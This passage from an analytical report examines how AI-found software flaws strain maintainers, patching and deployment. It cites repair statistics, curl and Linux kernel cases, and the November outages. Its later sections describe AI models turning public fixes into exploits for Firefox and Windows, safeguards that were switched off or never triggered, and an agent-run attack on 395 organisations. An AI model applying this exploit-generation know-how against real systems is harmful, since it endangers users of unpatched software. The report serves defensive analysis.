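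The formula also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If both use similar AI models, they may find the same flaws, which would favour defenders because fewer of the attackers' finds would stay secret. Older figures suggest little overlap. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports that attackers' and defenders' finds overlap by 9% in young software and 0.8% in mature products, according to a model of the zero-day market that HackerOne developed with researchers from MIT and Harvard. If the searches were independent, an overlap of 9% would mean that defenders had found about 9% of the flaws, so both kinds of software were still in the range where equal improvements help attackers. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* concludes more hopefully that better discovery tools are an efficient way to drain attackers' stockpiles, but that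 depends on defenders getting more from the tools than attackers do.

Garfinkel and Dafoe allow no new flaws during the search, and they say that defenders would win decisively in the long run if they could find most flaws faster than developers add new ones. Lohn and Jackson are less sure that discovery ever catches up. In their model, searchers find new flaws at a rate of

C × t^(−α),

where C is the initial weekly rate, t is the number of weeks and α measures how quickly the search dries up. If α is above 1, the total number of finds approaches a limit. If it is below 1, the total keeps growing. They estimated α at between 2 and 4 for a simple fuzzer and about 0.4 for the people in a reward programme, who found roughly 6 flaws a week at the start. By this formula, those people would still find 1.2 a week after a year. A more inventive searcher with an α of 0.04 would find about 5.

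This conflicts with Faghani's model, in which reports fall to η at a predictable pace. If AI becomes more inventive as well as faster, it will find flaws that earlier searchers never could, and the surge could last much longer than 87 months. Lohn and Jackson therefore warn that more inventive tools could keep flooding maintainers with flaws. They accept that the supply can't really be infinite, but its size has to be determined from evidence rather than from either formula.

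Two recent models include both attackers and a repair queue. In one, Yun and colleagues give an example with invented numbers in which 5 new flaws arrive per unit of time and attackers successfully exploit 2.06 of them, or 41%. They then multiply the arrival of flaws by four. If AI also makes both attackers and defenders four times faster, successful exploits rise to 8.24, but the exploited share stays at 41%, so the whole increase comes from the extra flaws. Over the long run, developers would have to write four times as many flaws to sustain that arrival rate, because faster discovery alone can't. If AI speeds up only attackers, successful exploits rise to 13.23, which is more worrying because the exploited share rises to 66%.

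Cosandal and colleagues hold the arrival rate of new flaws fixed. In their main model, each attacker who works on a flaw attracts others until a patch closes it. The average number of exploits per flaw is finite only if the attackers' growth rate is lower than both the defenders' discovery rate and their spare repair capacity. In the starting example, these three rates are 0.15, 0.25 and 0.20, and each flaw is exploited 34 times on average. Doubling the abilities of both sides changes the rates to 0.55, 0.50 and 1.20. Repair is still fast enough, but discovery is now slower than attacker growth, so the average becomes infinite. This happens because a few flaws stay open for a very long time. In practice, the number of vulnerable machines would limit the average.

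The result depends heavily on what doubling the attackers' abilities means. Cosandal and colleagues double the rate at which attackers gather but not the rate at which each one exploits the flaw and moves on. If the second rate doubles too, their formula gives an average of about 6.6 exploits per flaw, compared with the original 34. In their second model, attackers gradually lose interest and the average stays finite. Equal progress by attackers and defenders can therefore help either side, depending on which steps AI speeds up. A more robust conclusion is that defenders gain little by improving whichever of discovery and repair is already faster.

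### Faghani's simulation

Faghani also simulated a large organisation of 260 connected systems over 70 time steps. Each system had its own latent flaws, backlog and repair capacity, and a break-in to one could spread to others. Faghani varied k from 1 to 10 and tried three kinds of network: random connections, tight local clusters with a few long-distance links, and a network dominated by a few heavily connected hubs. As k rose, the backlog grew, and attackers compromised a larger share of the organisation and did so sooner. The damage was worse in the clustered and hub-dominated networks than in the random one.

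An unrepaired flaw does more harm in a network because it gives an intruder another way to move from one system to the next. Faghani derives a threshold similar to the one for an epidemic. Break-ins spread if compromised systems pass the intrusion on faster than staff can clean them up, and die out otherwise. A larger backlog makes spreading easier, but an organisation with many unrepaired flaws can sometimes still contain an intruder by restricting the connections between its systems (segmentation).

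Faghani then compared remedies in the hub-dominated network at k = 8. "Risk" here means the share of the organisation that attackers control at the end, with important systems counting for more.

| Remedy | Average backlog per system | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Double the repair capacity | 0.33 | 66% |
| Weaken the connections by 60% | 0.88 | 83% |
| Both | 0.34 | 62% |

According to the paper's abstract, segmentation, which weakens the connections in such networks, can reduce the spread of break-ins more than faster repair does. But in these figures, doubling repair capacity left a much lower risk than segmentation did, and adding segmentation to faster repair lowered the risk by only about three more percentage points. The two remedies are hard to compare fairly, since doubling the repair staff might cost far more or far less than segmentation.

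All the simulation's parameters are invented, and Faghani describes the results as a qualitative check on the model, not a measurement of real risk. The chosen values seem to make break-ins very easy. Even with doubled repair capacity and less than one unrepaired flaw per system, attackers controlled a fifth of the organisation, weighted by importance, within about 2.4 of the 70 steps. Faghani suggests fitting the model to companies' repair records, release schedules and past incidents, and expects data from even one large organisation to make it considerably more realistic.

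## Are maintainers keeping up with the reports?

The public figures on repair seem to conflict. Large vendors take about as long to fix a flaw as they did ten years ago, but most of the flaws that AI companies have reported in bulk to open-source projects are still unfixed.

### How long a fix takes

The longest series comes from the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a programme of the security company Trend Micro. ZDI buys flaws from researchers, reports them to the vendor and gives the vendor 120 days to release a fix. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its 14,738 advisories. For flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. In the latest quarter, the median was 148 days, the highest in the series, but that quarter covered only six weeks and 28 flaws.

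Chrome's developers have become faster at fixing reported flaws. They took a median of 50 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. When the report named an AI system as the finder, they took 16 to 26 days. Mosk found that vendors with early access to Mythos Preview had not slowed down on ZDI's reports either, and could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

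ZDI's steady median is weaker evidence than it looks. Vendors may plan their releases around the 120-day deadline, in which case they could lose a lot of spare capacity before the median changed. None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system, so the series mostly shows how vendors handled ordinary reports during the surge.

### What share of reports gets a fix

By 2 November, maintainers had patched 629 (12%) of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Lbath and colleagues separate the reports that an outside firm had reviewed from those that Anthropic had sent directly, and compare them with other programmes.

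| Programme | Period | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep | To October 2026 | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Google's Project Zero | 2019–2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz | To 2021, within 90 days | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| FuzzingBrain | To February 2026 | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot | 2019–2023, within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a firm | To November 2026 | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
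| Patch the Planet | To November 2026 | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| XBOW on HackerOne | To June 2025 | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | To November 2026 | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

Low fix rates predate the use of AI to find flaws. OSS-Fuzz and syzbot both run conventional fuzzers. OSS-Fuzz tests projects that have signed up for it, and their maintainers fixed 71% of its findings within 90 days. Syzbot sends kernel developers crash reports that they did not individually request, and they fixed 26% within 90 days.

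*Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) describes a similar result. Its pipeline searched GitHub for one common mistake that can let outsiders read files they should not see. It found 1,756 vulnerable projects, proved each flaw by exploiting it, had GPT-4 write a patch and reported the flaw to the maintainers. Maintainers fixed 14% of the flaws, although many were rated Critical.

Maintainers can also cope with large batches of reports. While Anthropic was checking its first Firefox findings, a Mozilla researcher asked it to send everything in bulk, without validating each one. Anthropic sent 112 reports. Mozilla had employees to handle them and fixed most of the issues in its next release.

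### Why both sets of figures can be right

Time-to-fix figures include only flaws that were fixed. Suppose a project receives 20 reports a month and fixes each in 60 days. Reports then rise to 200 a month, and the team fixes the 20 most serious each month, still in 60 days, but never reaches the others. The median time to fix is still 60 days, but the share of reports fixed has fallen from 100% to 10%.

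Slow fixes also show up late in the data. A flaw reported in September that takes 200 days to fix will not affect the median until spring 2027. The fixes behind ZDI's 148-day figure would typically be for flaws reported in May or June, so if the surge has slowed vendors down, the evidence would only now be starting to appear.

Many of the bulk programmes' reports are too recent for a fix to be due. By 22 May Anthropic had sent only 1,596 reports, to 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97. Since then it has sent about 650 more reports a month, and maintainers have added about 100 patches a month.

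But lack of time can't explain the whole gap. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those first 1,596 reports, 61% of the reports would still have been unpatched more than five months later. Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals. Doing the same here would lower the 61%, but more than 330 of the 1,596 reports would have to be duplicates for the unpatched share to fall below half.

The patch count is probably somewhat too low. Anthropic counts a patch only if it landed after the report was sent, which leaves out the earlier fixes that VulnCheck noticed. Anthropic may also not know about every fix.

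Having an outside firm check each report may explain some of the gap between 25% and 5%, but the unchecked reports are newer on average, because Anthropic was still having every report checked in April. The firms also receive the findings that look most severe, which maintainers would fix first anyway.

Patch the Planet's engineers, from the security company Trail of Bits, check findings before reporting them. In the first week they filed 51 issues and 64 proposed code changes with 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). One maintainer quoted by Trail of Bits said the reports were better than any others the project had received this year. Good reports evidently help, but maintainers still have to work through them, and they have fixed only 24% of the programme's findings. FuzzingBrain submitted a much smaller batch of 62 reports, of which 43 were confirmed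 and 36 fixed.

### curl

Daniel Stenberg, the founder and lead developer of curl, has described the flood of reports reaching his small team. He estimates that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers.

In 2025 the problem was invalid reports. AI chatbots invented functions and debugging sessions, and Stenberg writes in *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop* that fewer than one report in twenty was valid. The cURL project ended its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws, on 1 February 2026.

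Good AI-assisted reports had begun to arrive before that. Google's Big Sleep team reported a real vulnerability in August 2025, and a researcher using the ZeroPath analyser then sent over two hundred suspected problems, which led to about 50 bug fixes. From March 2026, most reports were of this kind. By April, 15–16% described real vulnerabilities, slightly above the rate before AI, and many of the rest described ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that invalid reports have practically disappeared and that the current problem, "high volume, high quality", is much harder.

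In a post that Willison (2026) shared on 26 May, Stenberg said curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. He already worked about 50 hours a week on curl and was now working more than ever, almost entirely on security reports.

The maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. They rested, reviewed code that had been waiting and enjoyed the work again. They know of no harm from the pause, though Stenberg conceded in August that it was too early to tell.

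Reports resumed, and on 14 October the curl project released fixes for 22 vulnerabilities. One was rated High severity, curl's first since 2023. A researcher at Anthropic had reported it on 15 September, and the curl team confirmed it within hours and brought the release forward by two weeks. The fix still took 29 days to reach users, which is quick by ZDI's standards.

Nearly all the other flaws are rated Low or Medium. Since 26 October the project has asked people to report these in its public issue tracker, where anybody can help assess them. Attackers can read the tracker too, and in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) Stenberg accepts that risk only for lesser flaws. The project can't refuse to assign CVE numbers to minor vulnerabilities, because the CVE Program has an appeals process and someone else would assign them instead.

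The new procedure had an early test on 5 November. The project had signed up for OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source software, which sent it 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers confirmed five, all of Low severity. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs at all. The remaining report was wrong, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described. That left 41 problems worth fixing, 11 of which were still open when Stenberg wrote about them.

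The project is keeping up with its most serious flaws. It manages the others partly by limiting the attention it gives them. It closed for a month, made minor reports public and now applies a stricter standard for what counts as a vulnerability. A count of CVE records would not show most of this.

### The Linux kernel

The kernel has far more developers than curl, but it had more automated reports than it could handle long before AI began finding flaws. Syzbot sent about 140 a month from 2019 to 2023, and developers fixed about 36 of each month's reports within 90 days. The 948 kernel flaws OpenAI found equal nearly seven months of syzbot reports, but they came with draft patches, so each should need less work than a bare crash report.

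Drafted patches still need reviewers, however. On 11 November, Tom's Hardware reported in *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* that Lorenzo Stoakes, a lead reviewer, was stepping back because of poor AI-written patches and a shortage of reviewers. The article includes the quotation "Nowadays it's pretty much half of what I see, if not more." These patches were proposed code changes of all kinds, not vulnerability reports. But security fixes need experienced reviewers too, so a large number of bad patches can delay those fixes even if the number of security reports stays the same.

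Lbath and colleagues note that the kernel's developers now also ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public. Others running similar models may well have found it too. In October, three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks.

### Which step is scarce?

For curl, the slow step is triage. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, an October talk, Stenberg (2026) said that understanding a report and deciding whether it describes a vulnerability takes hours to days. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick. Better reports take longer to assess, because a plausible claim about an odd combination of options needs careful checking. Several people also run the same tools, so the team receives detailed duplicates.

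One report a day, at four hours each, takes 28 hours of work a week. If each report takes two eight-hour days, the total is 112 hours a week, or nearly three full-time jobs. Once a vulnerability is confirmed, somebody has to change the code, work out which versions are affected, and write an advisory. After publication, other researchers use AI to look for mistakes in the fix.

Anthropic has the same difficulty, and calls human triage and review the rate-limiting step. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had sent only 1,862 to maintainers after human review. Some of the difference must be duplicates, but Anthropic says many confirmed bugs are waiting because of limited capacity. The maintainers' backlog is therefore smaller than the number of confirmed flaws that need attention.

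Triage is only one obstacle. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of Anthropic's reports, nearly six times as many as they had patched. A reply may only acknowledge receipt, so the figures don't show how many of these reports are waiting for a decision and how many for a fix. In the GitHub study, each report came with a proof and a patch, but most projects still did nothing. Some of those projects had probably been abandoned, with nobody left to handle the reports.

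Releasing a fix can also take most of the time, as it did with curl's High-severity flaw. Many users then need a backport, a version of the fix adapted to the older release they run. Some distributions may not have one ready when the flaw becomes public, as happened with Copy Fail. Applications built from many open-source components take even longer to fix, because each component needs its own patch and release, in sequence. No comparable figures exist for testing, where haste is most likely to produce a fix that breaks something or leaves the flaw open.

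### Bugonomics

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, turn this into an economic argument. By "bugonomics" they mean the costs and incentives of finding, proving, prioritising and fixing flaws. AI has made suspicions cheap, they argue, so the scarce goods are now validation, review and release. In slightly simplified form, their cost per accepted fix is

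(G + V + R + T) / n,

where G is the cost of generating the reports, V of checking them, R of preparing patches and tests, and T of the maintainers' review and release work. The number of accepted vulnerabilities is n. Proving how much damage a flaw could do costs extra.

They illustrate it with the 112 Firefox reports, of which Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. If an expert spent half an hour to two hours on each report, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking them all would cost $5,600 to $56,000. That could easily exceed the price of the model, which they guess at $5,000 to $20,000.

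If the model cost $10,000 and labor cost $150 an hour, with one hour to check each report and ten hours for the later steps on each vulnerability, each accepted fix would cost about $2,720. A free model would reduce this by only 17%. If the free model needed twice as many reports to find the same 22 vulnerabilities, the extra checking would raise the cost per fix to about $3,030, more than with the $10,000 model.

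The Firefox example overstates the waste, because the other 90 reports described real bugs and Mozilla was glad to have them. Stenberg similarly found most of the OSS-Scanner reports useful, but complained that the scanner labelled ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities, which makes extra work for maintainers. The formula also doesn't specify who bears V. For an unchecked report, it is the maintainer, who may be unpaid.

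In his talk, Stenberg quotes a more extreme case from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in engineers' time, not including fixes. The half-hour is an assumption, but the review would cost over $4,000 even at one minute each.

Pesoli and colleagues want companies that depend on open-source software to pay for checking and patching before they report a flaw. They would judge a programme by accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time. That is a better measure than the number of findings, but none of the large programmes publishes the hours. In May they also listed figures to watch over the following six months, including the accuracy of reports and the time to patch. Accuracy has since improved slightly by Anthropic's count, and ZDI's time to patch held steady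 until the small October sample, but both figures could be good even if maintainers were exhausted.

Money could buy more of those hours, but it reaches projects unevenly. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* that the Linux Foundation, which supports many projects besides Linux, took in $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects rely largely on volunteers, took in $2.4 million. Curl belongs to no such organisation and pays its few full-time developers from support contracts. It kept helping paying customers during the July closure, which gave worried companies a reason to sign up, but none did.

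## How quickly are fixes installed?

The fix for curl's High-severity flaw has been publicly available since 14 October, but it protects a device only once that device runs the new version. Many of curl's estimated thirty billion copies are inside products whose owners can't update curl themselves. A car's owner, for example, has to wait for the carmaker to notice the release, build it into the car's software, test it and send it out.

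### Where the time goes

Before a company can install a fix, it has to work out which of its machines need it. Its inventory may list an accounting program but not the libraries inside it, and the flaw may be in one of those libraries. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 308 people who work on software security. Teams reviewed the packages that come bundled with other packages only about half the time, and 60% of respondents said AI coding tools had increased the number of outside components in their code.

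The company then has to test the fix, because it may change something that another program relies on. In the survey, the most common reason given for postponing fixes was the risk of breaking something (28%), ahead of lack of time (22%).

A tested fix often waits for a maintenance window, a period when the company can restart the machine without too much disruption. A bank may allow this on certain nights, and a factory only when its production line stops. If the line stops every six months, a fix that arrives at a random moment waits three months on average, even if every other step is instant.

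Many organisations also stay on an old version for years, because moving to a new one would mean retesting everything that depends on it. They need the fix backported to their version, and sometimes nobody has done that. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) interviews Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security who looks for projects that have fixed a flaw in their development code but not in their latest release. Nisimi found that the maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability. The code change often cited a security advisory, so Nisimi could easily spot the missing backport, and an attacker could do so just as easily.

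Backporting is mostly manual because only the maintainers know which versions they still support, and small teams tend to spend their time on new features. Some projects created a label for fixes to backport but never used it. Nisimi reports thousands of results from automated scans, though the number of gaps an attacker could use may be much smaller. A company affected by one of these gaps can install every available update and still be vulnerable, and its records will show no missing patches.

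Some devices never get the fix. Makers of home routers and cheap cameras often stop issuing updates after a few years, although the devices keep working for much longer. Many owners also don't install the updates that are available. Industrial equipment can stay in service for decades. Once a maker stops supporting a device, the patch gap lasts until somebody replaces it.

### Browsers, phones and servers

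Browsers and phones are among the quickest to get fixes, because most download updates automatically. Company software varies widely in how quickly it gets them. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 3* (2019) measured how long nearly 300 organisations took to fix flaws in different suppliers' products.

| Supplier | Days to close 25% | Days to close 50% | Days to close 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
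| Microsoft | 14 | 37 | 134 |
| Google | 15 | 63 | 229 |
| Mozilla | 37 | 155 | 415 |
| Apple | 76 | 260 | 621 |
| Ubuntu | 180 | 287 | 1,345 |
| Cisco | 125 | 426 | 1,195 |
| Oracle | 200 | 549 | 1,128 |
| IBM | 225 | 578 | 1,253 |

Cyentia considers the gap between Microsoft and the slowest suppliers strong evidence that scheduled releases and automatic distribution help. Part of the gap is probably due to differences between the products. Oracle and IBM sell databases and other central systems that companies are reluctant to restart, and Cyentia notes that Oracle's Java is hard to update without breaking something. Automatic updating also has limits. Google updates its browser often, but many people forget to restart it to finish the update.

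Speed also varied by type of organisation. Healthcare institutions took 145 days to close half of their flaws with known exploits, while investment firms took 28. All these organisations were customers of Kenna Security, which sells software for managing vulnerabilities and commissioned the study, so other organisations may well have been slower.

### Known exploited flaws

The best recent figures come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which looks at flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue that organisations have every reason to fix first. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. They partly fixed another 58% and left 16% untouched, according to Blizine (2026). CyberScoop gives the sample as more than 13,000 organisations. Verizon's data end in November 2025, before this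 year's surge.

The median organisation also had more KEV flaws to patch, 16 compared with 11 a year earlier, according to CISO Platform's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Since 38% of 11 and 26% of 16 are both about four, a typical organisation seems to have finished patching about the same number in both years. This estimate is rough because it applies overall percentages to the median organisation.

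Counting each flaw on each machine as a separate case gives a better picture. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) does this with records from Qualys, a security company that contributed data to Verizon's report. The number of cases involving KEV flaws rose 78% in a year, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. The share still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw rose from 27% to 35%. These figures imply that organisations had closed about 216 million cases by day 28 in the first year and 343 million in the second, an increase of 59%.

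So organisations repaired many more machines without completely eliminating more flaws. A company may fix 950 of its 1,000 affected machines, but an attacker may need only one of the other 50. Abbasi's median time to close a single case was nine days, far below Verizon's 43 days for a full fix, probably also because a full fix means repairing every affected machine. About 9% of the cases, or 47 million, had no prospect of being closed soon.

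Verizon suggested that the data may show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on any process that depends on people to assess flaws and approve changes. Even the best organisations fixed only 30–40% of cases in the first week. Abbasi concludes that more staff and better tools can't close the gap and that companies need automatic repair. Qualys sells something close to this. A 59% increase in one year is evidence against a fixed limit on the total amount of work, though part of the increase may come from Qualys scanning more machines. The evidence for a limit on speed is better, since the median stayed at nine days.

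### What happens when arrivals double

In the 2019 study, Cyentia also found that a typical organisation closed about a tenth of its open flaws each month, whatever its size. The best performers closed nearly a quarter. The number of open flaws explained 93% of the variation in the number closed (on logarithmic scales). *Gaining Ground on the Vulnerability Battlefront* (Baker, 2022) reports that the typical monthly share had risen to about 15% by 2022.

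Suppose an organisation closes a share c of its open flaws each month and a new ones arrive. Then

open flaws next month = (1 − c) × open flaws now + a,

and the number settles at a/c. With 1,000 arrivals a month and c at 10%, that is 10,000 open flaws. If arrivals double, the number climbs towards 20,000 and reaches about 17,200 after a year. The average flaw still stays open for ten months, but twice as many are open at any time, and the staff eventually have to close 2,000 a month.

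This outcome is milder than the one in Faghani's model, which assumes fixed repair capacity. But Cyentia's pattern comes from comparing large organisations with small ones, and large ones have more staff, so it doesn't show what one organisation does when the number of new flaws it faces doubles. If the staff in the example could still close only 1,000 flaws a month, the total would reach 22,000 after a year and keep rising. Qualys's figures for KEV flaws fall between the two cases, because closures rose, but by less than the load.

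Bundled updates make a roughly constant share more plausible. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws this October and about 170 a year earlier, but each was a single update to install. However, a larger bundle changes more code, so it has more ways to break something, and administrators will find it harder to identify the change responsible.

Organisations can also choose what to fix first. In 2019, about half were falling behind on flaws with known exploits. In Baker's later figures, 60% were reducing the number of such flaws and 17% were keeping pace, which leaves 23% falling behind. In a simulation in Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 8*, choosing the right flaws to fix reduced risk more than installing more patches did. Verizon's figures for 2025 suggest that organisations have since lost some of their progress on flaws with known exploits.

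### The strain in 2026

No comparable measurements cover the 2026 surge yet, but several organisations have changed how they work. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, is moving to kernel updates every two weeks, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). When possible, it will also offer a safe workaround, such as turning off the vulnerable feature, within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw's disclosure. Such a workaround could have helped Ubuntu users in the first days after the Copy Fail disclosure. The new schedule means up to 26 kernel updates a year, each of which normally requires a server restart.

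In the Linux Foundation survey, 83% of respondents were concerned about the extra maintenance from frequent updates, and 44% felt prepared for it. Among teams with somebody responsible for AI threats, 43% fixed most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of other teams. They may have done better simply because they have more money.

Installing fixes can cost far more than finding flaws. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 1,000 contractors that Bank of America brought in would cost $4 million for each full-time week, more than three times what OpenAI spent on its search of the Linux kernel. Every other organisation that runs the same software also has to pay for its own installation.

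### The November outages

Between 12 and 17 November, millions of Microsoft 365 users lost email service, the Federal Aviation Administration halted departures across the US, and Chase, Apple and a classified National Security Agency network had outages. Hendrix and Faler took the outages as a sign that the rush to patch was breaking systems.

The most direct evidence that rushed fixes caused outages is second-hand. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeats a Washington Sun story based on three unnamed sources, who described private talks with members of Congress. The sources said Wall Street executives and the NSA had reported that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws temporarily overwhelmed their systems. The Next Web, which published Stanciuc's article, did not verify the story, and administration officials said the outages were not connected. The banks and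 the NSA should know what happened to their own systems, but they have little basis for explaining the failures at Microsoft and the FAA.

In its incident report, Microsoft (2026) instead attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect that made email gateway servers stop responding under heavy load. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the defect came from a July update. More than 80% of the affected gateway servers failed, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026).

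An update caused this outage, but Microsoft had installed it four months earlier, in July. Microsoft was already releasing unusually many security fixes that month, so it could have missed the defect because it was rushing. Blaming the surge would require showing that the update was a security fix and that Microsoft had tested it less carefully than usual, and neither is publicly known.

The FAA's outage involved new equipment. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a faulty router during routine maintenance (Boggs, *What caused the FAA ground stop?*, 2026). The agency stopped installing routers of that type and disabled the 68 others already in place (Moon, *FAA suspends installation of router that led to a ground stop*, 2026). As of 17 November, it had not determined the root cause (ABC News, *FAA halts router installation following nationwide ground stop*, 2026). An automated news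 summary from 1 December attributes the failure to two incompatible router models (AiSeek, *FAA ground stop on Nov. 13 disrupted about 18,000 flights*, 2026). Former White House official Anne Neuberger distinguishes the FAA's "ancient" systems, which need upgrading anyway, from the pressures AI has created (McMillan, *What’s Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel*, 2026).

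*Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026) lists explanations for the outages that include a software release and an internal update, either of which could have contained security fixes. Hurried patching may therefore have contributed to some of the outages, most plausibly those at the banks and the NSA, but nobody has publicly shown that it caused any of them. Showing this would require an incident report that identifies the patch, the flaw it fixed and how it made the system fail. The claim that hurried patching caused outages could itself slow down patching, because fear of breaking something is already the most common reason for postponing a fix.

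## How soon are published flaws attacked?

A company that delays installing a fix risks being attacked through the flaw in the meantime. For the first few weeks this risk used to be fairly low. Comparing the code before and after a fix narrows the search from millions of lines to a handful, but the attacker still has to recognise which change matters, understand what was wrong with the old code and write an exploit, and few people had the skills to do this. Xiao and colleagues recall that the WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft's fix, and that a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in networking equipment, took about two weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

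If AI made it quick and easy to analyze fixes, each disclosure would be more dangerous. Attackers would have exploits while more machines were still unpatched, and they could try to derive exploits from many more fixes. When every exploit took an expert several weeks, most published flaws weren't worth the effort, so administrators could delay patching many of them without much risk.

### Turning fixes into exploits

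In June 2026 Xiao and colleagues tested six Claude models on 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine. The models had the code changes and working copies of the engine from before and after each fix, but no internet access. They first had to crash the old version without crashing the new one, to show they had found the right flaw. Opus 4.5 managed this for two of the 18 fixes, Opus 4.8 for 11 and Mythos Preview for 14. Mythos Preview's quickest crash took about 12 minutes, and all but one of its crashes took less than 40 minutes.

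Mythos Preview then turned eight of the crashes into working exploits. The first took just under an hour and the slowest roughly 12 hours. Firefox users would have waited 18 days for the release containing the first of those fixes. Opus 4.8 produced two exploits, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 one each.

The times are the best of three attempts at each stage. Some flaws were much easier than others, and Mythos Preview produced the crash in all 50 attempts for only seven of the 18 fixes. As in Anthropic's earlier Firefox experiment, the exploits worked against the engine alone, without the browser's sandbox. Anthropic also switched off the safeguards on its public models for the test.

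The second part of the study used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, all of which let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the computer. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models had to work from the compiled programs. Mythos Preview crashed the system through 18 of the flaws within six hours, for about $2,200. It gained full control through eight, for $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each. No other model gained full control.

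Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview caused crashes with 13 of those 14 and gained full control through one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely". An administrator who uses these ratings to decide which fixes can wait is relying on an estimate of what human attackers would find worthwhile.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person can now turn a month's fixes into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. That claim is too strong for the number of fixes released this autumn. They spent an average of about $750 on each of the 21 Windows flaws for which they attempted a full exploit, including the 13 where they failed. At that price, trying all 726 Windows flaws that Microsoft fixed in November would cost about $540,000. An intelligence service could afford that. A lone criminal would still have to choose which flaws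 to try, but may need only one working exploit.

### An open-weight model against the current Firefox

Anthropic's test did not show whether attackers without access to Mythos Preview could do the same. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarises an experiment by Epoch AI with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in August. The experiment targeted the full browser, in the version people were using at the time.

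The attack is possible because Mozilla puts fixes into Firefox's public source code before it releases the version that contains them. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements and gives no details of the flaws. GLM 5.3 recognised the security fixes anyway, chose which flaws to attack and built a web page that copied a file from the visitor's computer as soon as it loaded. A real attacker could have used such a page to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

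It succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 of the 48 hours the researchers allowed. People who had installed every available update were still vulnerable, because Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet included them in an update.

However, the attacks on the most recent Firefox versions needed a separate, unpublished flaw as well as the public fixes. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. The $1,000 also excludes preparation. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. Similar attempts on Chrome cost around $100,000 and failed. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger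 open-weight model might succeed. They described the task to the model as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them.

### A real attack run by AI agents

*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article published by the investment firm a16z, describes an attack campaign that the security company GreyNoise investigated. On 31 August, a single operator used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program used by schools and offices. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model. They built a test laboratory, wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier and obtained a list of targets from an internet scanning service. They broke into the first real victim less than four hours after starting with an empty workspace. The next morning, they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organisations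 in 48 countries, half of them schools.

This campaign was unusual because one person could attack so many organisations at once. The agents did in hours what would once have taken a team of specialists much longer, but the first break-in came four days after disclosure, which is an ordinary delay. Time to exploit alone would therefore not show how this campaign differed from others.

Lbath and colleagues accept that attackers have used AI agents in several incidents, but they found no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to these agents.

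### Why the figures on speed disagree

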